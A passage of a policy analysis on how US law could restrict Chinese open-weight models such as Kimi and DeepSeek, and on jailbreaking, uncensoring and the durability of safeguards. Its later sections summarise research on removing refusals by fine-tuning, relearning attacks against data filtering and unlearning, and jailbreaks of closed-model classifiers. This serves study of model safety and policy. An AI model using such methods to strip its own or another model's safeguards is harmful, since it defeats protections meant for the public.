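The last worry is commercial dependence. Beijing could stop the releases or change the terms after American companies have built products on Chinese models. This dependence is milder than dependence on a foreign service, because a company keeps every copy it has downloaded and would lose access only to later versions.

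### Supply-chain rules

In 2019 Trump issued an executive order that lets the Commerce Department block dealings in information technology and services from companies under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, including China. Commerce usually proceeds against one company at a time. It opens a case, often on another agency's referral, and assesses whether the transactions pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk. It then consults other departments and sends the company a provisional decision. The company has 30 days to object or offer a remedy before Commerce publishes its final decision. Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of products, as it did in January 2025 for internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian software.

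Commerce issued its first full prohibition under these rules in June 2024, against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. It argued that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to misuse software that has deep access to customers' computers. Kaspersky had to stop new American sales within a month and stop sending updates at the end of September. Commerce also prohibited other companies from reselling the software or building it into their own products. Existing users could legally keep using the software, though Commerce urged them to switch.

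That last concession would matter much more for a model. Antivirus software becomes nearly useless without updates, so most customers had to leave anyway, but a copy of Kimi downloaded the day before a prohibition would work just as well a year later.

A similar order against Moonshot would first affect hosts, which would have to take the files down. It would also bar businesses from downloading new versions or selling products that contain the model. If Commerce followed the approach it took with Kaspersky, people who already had a copy would not be penalized for using it. But the rules define a transaction broadly enough to include use, so officials could try to restrict that too.

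Commerce would also have to show that a foreign party still has an interest in the transaction, which is harder when an American downloads a free file from an American company. Kimi's licence helps Commerce make that case, because Moonshot keeps its copyright and requires some large hosts to sign an agreement. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the very permissive MIT licence, as National Law Review noted, and so kept much less control that Commerce could cite as evidence of a foreign interest.

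### Emergency powers and informational materials

The supply-chain rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which a president can also use directly by declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat and forbidding dealings in property in which the foreign party has an interest. The Treasury usually administers these prohibitions as sanctions, which can take effect the same day and without warning to the target. Sanctions on Moonshot would bind everyone in the United States, including companies that host or use its models. It is much less clear whether a person who only kept running an old copy would be dealing in Moonshot's property.

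In a similar case, the Treasury in 2022 sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the parts of the service's software that nobody could alter or control were not property that the Treasury could block. Published weights resemble that software because their developer can't recall them, but Moonshot's copyright is a real difference.

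IEEPA also has an exception that fits published weights fairly well. In 1988 Congress took away the president's power to ban the import or export of informational materials, such as books, films and recordings, and in 1994 it extended the exception to every format and means of transmission. Two federal judges blocked Trump's 2020 attempt to remove TikTok from American app stores, partly because they found that the videos shared on the app were informational materials.

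No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify for the exception. A challenger would argue that they are data, complete when published and free for anyone to read or copy. The government would answer that people download a model to use it as a tool, and that Congress had newspapers and films in mind. Treasury rules generally apply the exception to existing works but not to those made to order, so it would protect a finished file better than a chatbot that writes a new answer for every customer. The supply-chain rules draw on the same statute, so a host could also raise the exception against a Commerce prohibition. Kaspersky's antivirus product was easier to prohibit because few people would consider it a publication.

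### The Entity List

An interagency committee led by the Commerce Department decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs only a majority vote to add a company and gives no advance notice. Once a company is listed, anyone who wants to send it items covered by export-control law needs a licence, which officials often refuse.

Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. In law, the list controls what Americans send to a listed company and generally not what they get from it. When Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, Google had to stop supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, but Americans could keep the phones they owned. A source in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) said that listing the laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but a listing does not generally have that effect in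 law.

The Commerce Department added Z.ai, an open-weight developer, to the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military modernise. The listing did not stop the company from releasing models or Americans from downloading them, and government evaluators praised its GLM-5.2 model in the summer of 2026.

So a listing would not directly require a host to delete anything, or bind a person who holds a copy. But a business would have to be careful about what it sends to the developer. National Law Review warned companies that they can risk a violation through the way they interact with a Chinese model. For example, an engineer who sends unpublished code to a listed developer may need a licence. Some companies would drop the model to avoid such questions, which may be what the source meant by "effectively".

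### A statute that names companies

Congress can avoid the limits of IEEPA by passing a new law, as it did against TikTok in April 2024. That law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, about nine months to sell the app. After that, app stores could no longer distribute or update it, and internet hosting companies could no longer support it. Companies that violated the ban faced fines of up to $5,000 for each American user, but users broke no law by keeping the app. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025, but Trump put off enforcing it for about a year while his administration arranged a deal.

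The president can apply the same law to other companies, but only if their apps let people create accounts and share content with one another. A file of weights doesn't do this, so Congress would need a new statute to cover Kimi or Qwen. That statute could easily copy the current law's duties on hosts. A forced sale would make less sense, because a new owner of Moonshot could not change the copies already in circulation.

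Whether such a law would apply to a business or private person running their own copy depends on how Congress wrote it. A law like the one on TikTok would not affect them. A ban on possession would cover them, but enforcing it would mean looking for model files on private computers.

### Procurement bans

Restrictions have gone furthest in government purchasing. The main legal tool is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of a 2017 DHS directive against Kaspersky that applied only to federal agencies (Mayer Brown, 2025). The act set up an interagency council, to which anyone can refer a product or supplier. The council reviews the evidence and recommends whether to exclude the supplier from future contracts or remove its products from existing systems. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones and the Director of National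 Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The first order under the act, issued in 2025, targeted Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software.

Federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek from government devices before there was any order about models. The Pentagon's information-technology agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, within days of the app's success, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also kept it off government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia had imposed their own bans by mid-February, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). These measures mostly concerned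 the app, and the state bans applied to public employees and equipment.

The DHS order against DeepSeek is broader. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, and it took effect that day but became public only on 19 October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter 26 June.) Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with its technology. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) adds that agencies had 60 days from the order to request exceptions, for example where removal would harm a critical function. Counted from 24 July, that period ended in September, before most suppliers could have known about the order.

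Mullin's reasons apply more to DeepSeek's app than to its weights. He cited prompts being sent to China, servers within reach of Chinese authorities and the collection of users' personal data. None of these concerns applies when an American contractor runs the weights on its own machines, yet the order appears to cover the contractor's product too. His better reason for covering that product is that it might contain a hidden flaw.

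The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek off its systems. It also requires security standards for the AI that the department buys, which will cover model weights and bind contractors that develop, store or host such systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). As Lau and colleagues noted, Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This listing restricts the department's dealings with Alibaba.

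A procurement ban binds federal agencies and the companies that sell to them. It covers a company that hosts a model only as a government supplier, and it doesn't cover private individuals who have a copy. Contractors may still struggle to tell how far their duties extend. After the Acronis order, National Law Review wrote that they had to guess what counted as prohibited "use". The government can also use this power against US companies. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge suspended parts of the action the next month.

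### The dispute of July 2026

Officials had tried to go beyond procurement in 2025. Axios reported that they prepared four measures besides the device bans:

- Commerce considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List.
- Commerce also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.
- The NSA and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using the models.
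- The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four drafts. Axios' account comes from unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor Commerce answered its questions, so outsiders can't tell how close any of the drafts came to approval.

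Moonshot reopened the argument on 16 July 2026 by releasing Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. It promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Some of the people who had blocked the earlier drafts, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had already left. On 20 July Axios reported that momentum for a ban was returning. One of its sources said every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models.

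What each company lobbied for is disputed. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised opposition. In public, OpenAI signed the July statement in favour of open weights. Anthropic did not, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a ban on open models would be protectionist and ineffective (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Amodei asked instead for action on chip exports and distillation, and for stronger testing of all models. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still want penalties for the Chinese developers that publish them.

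The administration drew much the same distinction. On 24 July Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as a way to make smaller models but called covert copying on an industrial scale unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Mullin signed the DeepSeek order the same day, according to the more common dating. DHS quietly barred DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies while the public debate was about a general ban, which was never imposed.

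By 4 December, Commerce had not announced a supply-chain prohibition on a Chinese model or a rule based on its 2025 drafts, and the order on hosts' liability had not appeared. The September warning about distillation is a partial successor to the advisory, but it concerns the copying of American models rather than the danger of running Chinese ones.

### Bills on Chinese models

Senator Hawley introduced the most sweeping bill on 29 January 2025, the week of DeepSeek's breakthrough. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, exports of American AI to China, and joint research with Chinese institutions. Downloading weights from a Chinese site would probably count as an import, and the criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison. This is the only proposal here that would plainly apply to private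 individuals who download a model, though its effect on copies they already had is less clear. There is no public sign that the bill has moved beyond committee.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would have the council behind the DeepSeek order publish a list of AI made by companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Federal agencies would have to stop buying and using the listed AI, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A narrower Senate bill, listed in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would have the White House budget office write standards for removing the DeepSeek app. Neither bill appears to have become law. The House committee chairs who called in November for a wider federal ban wanted it to go beyond DeepSeek, roughly as the No Adversarial AI Act would, as Yeni Safak's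 *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported.

The annual defence bill is the most likely vehicle for any such limits before the session ends, because Congress nearly always passes one. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed eight days earlier to open debate on its own (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Field (2026) wrote in July, in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, that both chambers' drafts deal with sourcing prohibitions and supply-chain risk. When Lau and colleagues described the negotiations on 1 December, the AI provisions lawmakers were fighting over concerned chip exports and did not include a general ban on Chinese models. However, negotiators can add a clause very late, and a ban limited to the Pentagon and its contractors would be easy to add.

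### Soft law as an alternative

The administration may not need any of these powers. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios in July that "what's actually happening is slower and more durable", and pointed to procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on American companies. Another person described an effort to publicise possible backdoors in Chinese models while encouraging American alternatives.

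Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist and former White House adviser, described the method in a post on X that month: "You just need to direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) later quoted this as advice to the government, but Ball says he was predicting the approach, not recommending it. His text fits either reading. If it was a prediction, it is some evidence of what officials find practical, because Ball knows the White House, whereas a recommendation from an OpenAI strategist would mainly be evidence of what would suit OpenAI.

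An agency can discourage companies from using Chinese models by publishing a warning that isn't legally binding. A company's lawyers, auditors and insurers then ask how it knows its Chinese model is safe. It has no good answer, because nobody can prove that a set of weights contains no hidden behaviour. At some point, keeping the Chinese model costs the company more than switching to an American one, even if the American model itself is more expensive. The agency never has to demonstrate a flaw, and companies have little to challenge in court, since judges seldom review guidance that imposes no legal duty. Wang Shouyang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Global Times that this is why the method takes Washington little effort. He has an obvious interest in portraying it as unfair, but his account of how it works matches Ball's.

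David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, objected to the whole direction of policy. He wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly by revenue, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He was accusing them of regulatory capture, the use of rules to keep rivals out. The accusation applies to soft law, such as a campaign of warnings, at least as much as to a formal ban. Commerce has to publish its reasons for a supply-chain prohibition, and the target may reply. A campaign of warnings requires neither, so outsiders find it harder to tell whether it reflects a real security finding or a competitor's lobbying. Sacks's argument doesn't show that the security concerns are false, because Chinese models could carry hidden flaws even if every company that complained about them stood to profit.

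Ball's prediction has only partly come true. The DeepSeek order and the September advisory add to the legal and reputational risk of using a Chinese model, and officials are considering a duty to disclose such use. But agencies have not issued the flood of guidance he described.

### A company running a fine-tuned Kimi model

Suppose an Ohio software company has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, fine-tuned it on old support conversations and now runs it on its own servers to answer questions in a customer-service product. Most buyers are banks, and one civilian agency is interested. Under the law as of 4 December 2026, the company could keep doing this. The DeepSeek order doesn't name Moonshot, Kimi's developer, but before selling to the agency, the company should check whether it used a DeepSeek model anywhere in building the product.

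Under a supply-chain prohibition like the one on Kaspersky, the company could keep running its existing copy of Moonshot's model for its own staff, but it could no longer download new versions or sell a product containing the model. Its lawyers would first check whether the prohibition covered derivatives. If it did not, they would argue that the fine-tuned weights are the company's own work, and Commerce would reply that nearly all of the fine-tuned model's ability comes from Kimi.

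Emergency sanctions would bar the company from paying Moonshot or making any agreement with it. That might not affect a small firm using a free model, but one large enough to need Moonshot's separate hosting licence could no longer get it. To keep using the weights safely, the company would want written permission from the Treasury, or a court ruling that weights are informational materials.

If the Commerce Department put Moonshot on the Entity List, a company already running Moonshot's model could keep it in place. The company would have to tell its engineers not to send Moonshot unpublished code, technical data or the fine-tuned weights without a licence.

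A statute modelled on the TikTok law would apply to anyone who distributes Kimi or hosts it for others. It would probably not cover the company's own servers as long as customers received only answers, not the weights. If the company rented servers instead, the cloud provider might refuse to host the model to avoid the risk of fines. Under Hawley's bill, any further download from a Chinese site would probably be a crime, and any joint research with Moonshot might be too.

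If DHS extended its order to Moonshot, the company would have to stop using Moonshot's model in its product for DHS or stop selling to the agency. It could build a separate version on an American model for federal buyers and leave the banks' version unchanged. Once it held a federal contract with the standard clause, it would also have to check a government database for new exclusion orders at least every three months and report within three business days any prohibited product it found in its work on the contract.

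A warning from a banking regulator would not require the company to do anything, but the banks would send the company a questionnaire asking where the model came from, who had tested it and how quickly the company could replace it.

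## Jailbreaking, uncensoring and limits on modifying models

A law against modifying models would need some way to distinguish the Ohio company's customer-service version of Kimi from a copy altered so that it no longer refuses to help with a cyberattack, because both were made by changing the weights. Jailbreaking doesn't change the weights, so it poses a different problem for developers and legislators.

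| Act | What changes | Who can do it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Only the text that the user types | Anyone who can use the model, open or closed | Patch its own service, close the user's account or withdraw the model; nothing about a downloaded copy |
| Uncensoring | The weights, so that the model stops refusing | Anyone with the weights, some skill and rented computing power | Nothing about existing copies; it can only build the next model differently |
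| Ordinary fine-tuning | The weights, to suit a task | Anyone with the weights, and customers of a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service | Screen the work on its own service; nothing about a downloaded copy |

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 and began restoring access less than three weeks later, according to Mondaq, but no developer can withdraw a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of open-weight models also cannot enforce a defence during or after someone else's fine-tuning.

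Ordinary fine-tuning can also partly uncensor a model. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless material, the models became more likely to answer harmful requests. A company can therefore weaken a model's safeguards without intending to, and perhaps without noticing.

### The durability argument

A common argument against regulating open weights runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
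2. Developers therefore cannot comply with a rule that requires safeguards to last after release.
3. Such a rule would therefore amount to a ban on capable open-weight models.

An opponent of regulation may conclude from this argument that Congress should not pass the rule, while someone who fears open release may conclude that nobody should publish the weights. Each premise is partly true, and how far it holds depends on the kind of safeguard and danger.

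### Removing refusals

Most safeguards in open-weight models are trained refusals. The developer teaches the model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. Someone with the weights can remove these refusals at modest cost, and other people can then download the modified model.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, including five to which other researchers had added special defences. They tampered with each model in nine ways, some malicious and some innocent, and searched for the settings that did the most damage. An automated grader scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to compliant, specific and convincing answers. The researchers counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning,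 because a compliant model poses little threat if tampering has destroyed its abilities.

Every model's worst score was above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were just as easy to alter in a smaller trial. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it had cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18, a loss few developers would accept. The grader scores how helpful an answer looks, however, so the study doesn't establish that a criminal could act on the answers. It also leaves out safeguards that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place.

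### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and studied how dangerous it would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

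The team first rewarded a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its performance on general benchmarks held up. They then trained it further in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

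They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The cybersecurity training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and in the simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, no model succeeded without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" in either field.

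This is good evidence about one model in August 2025, and it supports the first premise, since the refusals disappeared. But gpt-oss passed because it was not capable enough to be very dangerous even without its safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated the model, because their training sets were small, their software tools were basic, and they did not try training it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier.

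METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine of them. METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. The review did not cover what might happen if, say, a biology start-up retrained the model extensively for legitimate purposes and published the result for others to build on.

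The finding does not carry over to newer models. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, which makes it roughly level with the closed models of autumn 2025. By then OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but a developer releasing a leading open model in late 2026 would need to repeat the study. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" level, and that continuing to release them safely would probably require new methods.

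### Leaving the knowledge out

One such method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter of their two filters rejected any document with two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The less strict filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for further review. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

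They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over as many as 10,000 steps (a step is one small update to the weights). The filtered models still resisted relearning it, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

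A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. So Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, went further than the paper when he told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The paper also concedes that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. That attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

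The researchers think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The fairly harmless material they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Text that taught weapon-making might cost more and require experts, though nobody has measured this. Their models were far weaker than current ones, and multiple-choice questions about biology are an imperfect measure of the ability to make a weapon.

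### What the 2026 studies add

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text, because a dangerous passage may appear in an otherwise harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A document-filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two medical exams, the token-filtered model did little better than guessing, while its scores in other subjects, including biology, stayed about the same. The effect grew with model size.

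Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step, also with medicine as the substitute. They filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during training, used some of them to push the model away from predicting medical text correctly. Afterwards they counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For models of about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

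| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The attacker needed about 20 times as much text to defeat suppression as to defeat document filtering, compared with only three times as much in the smallest models. Yet the 2.09 million tokens needed to defeat suppression is roughly 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's training data. Every safeguard failed within the budget that Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker. They acknowledge they have not shown that the trend continues in larger models or applies to truly hazardous subjects.

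Document filtering failed here after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required specific facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next token in medical papers. A model may quickly improve at prediction by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary before it learns much medicine. On medical exam questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models still lagged behind the filtered ones at the end of the attack. The figure of 2.09 million tokens therefore probably understates how much training it would take to restore usable knowledge, but nobody knows by how much.

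The studies find that "unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, is much less durable than filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one widely used unlearning method failed after 50 fine-tuning steps, compared with 350 for strict filtering. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) explains that a low score just after unlearning may mean the method has hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a more robust method but warns that it is not a complete guarantee, and recommends pairing it with access controls and monitoring, both of which a developer loses when it publishes the weights.

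So the first premise is true of refusals and probably true of unlearning, but less certain for knowledge that a model never had. A determined attacker can supply that knowledge, though doing so may take expertise and data that many attackers lack.

### Would a durability rule be a ban?

The second premise depends on what "durable" means in the rule. If it means that nobody can ever remove the safeguard, no developer can comply. Congress could instead require that the model still be unable to perform certain dangerous tasks after an attacker with a stated budget has retrained it by a stated amount. OpenAI's study is roughly a test of this kind, and gpt-oss passed by the company's own standard. A developer could comply with such a rule by filtering the training data or by releasing a model that isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

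Such a rule would need better tests than those now available. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that no defence has withstood more than several hundred when tested by outsiders. A regulator therefore could not rely on developers' own results. It also could not use a threshold like OpenAI's, which has not been made public.

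The third premise is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Weapons biology contains many such facts, and a model without them could still write, translate and program well. Hacking skills overlap heavily with programming skills, so it is hard to see what a developer could filter out to make a model bad at attacking software but still good at writing it. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, Wallace and colleagues mostly blamed general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time and giving up too early. Developers are working hard to fix these weaknesses because customers want models that can finish long jobs.

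A durability rule for biology might therefore permit powerful open models whose developers had left out a narrow field of knowledge. A similar rule for cybersecurity, the subject of Commerce's intervention in June, would come close to banning the best open-weight coding models once they were capable enough to cross the rule's threshold.

### The comparison with jailbroken closed models

Defenders of open weights correctly reply that closed models are not secure either. Rathi and Radford write that even the classifiers that closed developers use to screen requests and answers "fall to cheap-to-find jailbreaks". O'Brien and colleagues judge that such classifiers can greatly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. It would be unfair to require perfect safety from open-weight models when no closed model achieves it. A jailbroken closed model may also be more dangerous than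 an open-weight one if it is much more capable.

Jailbreaking a closed model and uncensoring an open one are less comparable over time. A jailbreak may stop working after the developer's next update, and the developer can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and give evidence to the police. An uncensored copy keeps working, and nobody else sees what its owner asks. Its owner can also train it further in a dangerous field, which can't be done with prompts alone. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that worked on the filtering study, similarly argues that suppressing knowledge with refusals and input filters is plausible only where users have to go through an interface that the developer monitors.

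Jailbreaks undermine the claim that keeping weights private keeps dangerous abilities out of reach, but publishing the weights may still add to the danger. A skilled attacker who needs one answer may find little difference between jailbreaking a private model and using an open-weight one. The difference is larger for someone who needs months of reliable help, or who lacks the skill to find a new jailbreak each time the old one fails.

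### Lawful reasons to modify a model

Most people who modify models have ordinary commercial reasons. O'Brien and colleagues note that organisations routinely fine-tune models on their own documents for specialised tasks. Even this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a ban on any change that weakens safeguards would apply to these organisations too. They would have to test every fine-tuned version for dangers unrelated to their business.

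Security testing often requires deliberate uncensoring. OpenAI had to remove gpt-oss's refusals to learn what the model could do without them. Independent researchers need the same freedom. Hossain and colleagues used thousands of altered versions of models and found defences that did not work as well as their inventors claimed. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could look for weaknesses.

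Some modifications are meant to remove a foreign government's restrictions. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to remove Chinese government censorship and published the result in February 2025 as R1 1776, which Wallace and colleagues cite as one of several publicly available "uncensored" models. Technically, Perplexity did what other uncensorers do, which is train a model not to refuse, but it targeted different refusals. If Congress banned the removal of any safeguard a developer had installed, American companies could not legally remove Beijing's censorship from a model.

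Refusals meant for the general public can also obstruct professionals. A security consultant may need working attack code to test a client's network with the client's permission. A toxicologist has to discuss poisons, and a prosecutor may need summaries of evidence that a model would refuse to process. A closed developer can give verified customers a less restricted service. With open weights, professionals can loosen the restrictions themselves and keep confidential material on their own machines, but people who intend harm can loosen them too.

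### What a law on modification could target

A law could apply to the person who alters a model, the maker of the tools, whoever distributes the altered copy, or the person who uses it to do harm. That choice would largely determine how many of these lawful uses the law disrupts.

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. It also forbids supplying tools that are primarily designed for circumvention, have little other commercial purpose, or are marketed for it. Section 1201 probably doesn't cover uncensoring today, because a model's refusals don't control access to a copyrighted work and anyone who has downloaded open weights already has the whole file.

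Congress could write a similar statute for AI safeguards. The test for tools would be useful because it would spare general fine-tuning software but cover a program made and advertised for stripping out refusals. Exceptions would be harder to get right. Section 1201 has permanent ones for encryption research and security testing, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years. But the temporary exceptions cover only the act of circumvention, so a person may be allowed to break a digital lock while nobody is allowed to supply the software for it. In October 2024 the Librarian declined to exempt researchers who probe generative AI for bias and other harms, after being advised that their difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from section 1201. An AI statute with narrow exceptions could leave outside testers worse off than they are now.

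California's SB 1047, by contrast, would have made the original developer partly responsible for what other people did to its model. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Responsibility would have passed to someone who modified the model only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Uncensoring a model costs a tiny fraction of that, so the developer would have remained responsible for nearly every uncensored copy.

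This bill came closer than any other major American bill to the rule in the durability argument, but it required reasonable care, not safeguards that nobody could remove. A developer might have met that standard with filtering and a worst-case study like OpenAI's, but a court could still have later found its care inadequate. Some developers would have kept their weights private to avoid that risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

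European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 treat a person who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider, with legal duties under the EU's AI Act, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were that large. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, which by that rough measure is about 1/600 of the threshold. The rule would apply to companies that have in effect built a new model, but to practically no one who only uncensors an existing one.

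A threshold based on computing power can't separate dangerous modifications from harmless ones, because the dangerous ones often require little computing power. Legislators could instead regulate altered models by their purpose. A British bill introduced in 2025 took this approach to AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, making it a crime to create, possess or distribute them. That definition is narrow enough to affect few legitimate users. A rule covering any "model without safeguards" would be much broader and would include many base models, which developers release before training them to refuse anything.

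Rules on distributing uncensored models would be easier to enforce than rules on making them, which would mean policing private computers. Hosts could take down models that their makers advertise as uncensored. Some makers would then drop the label, and hosts would have to test models to find out which had lost their safeguards. Hosts would also need a policy for models like R1 1776.

Laws can punish harmful use without restricting modification, and many already do. Breaking into computers and developing biological weapons are federal crimes whatever software the offender uses. Congress could add heavier penalties for using an uncensored model to commit such crimes. People could still modify models for any lawful reason, but the penalties would apply mainly after the harm was done and would do little to deter someone planning a mass killing.

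### Federal proposals

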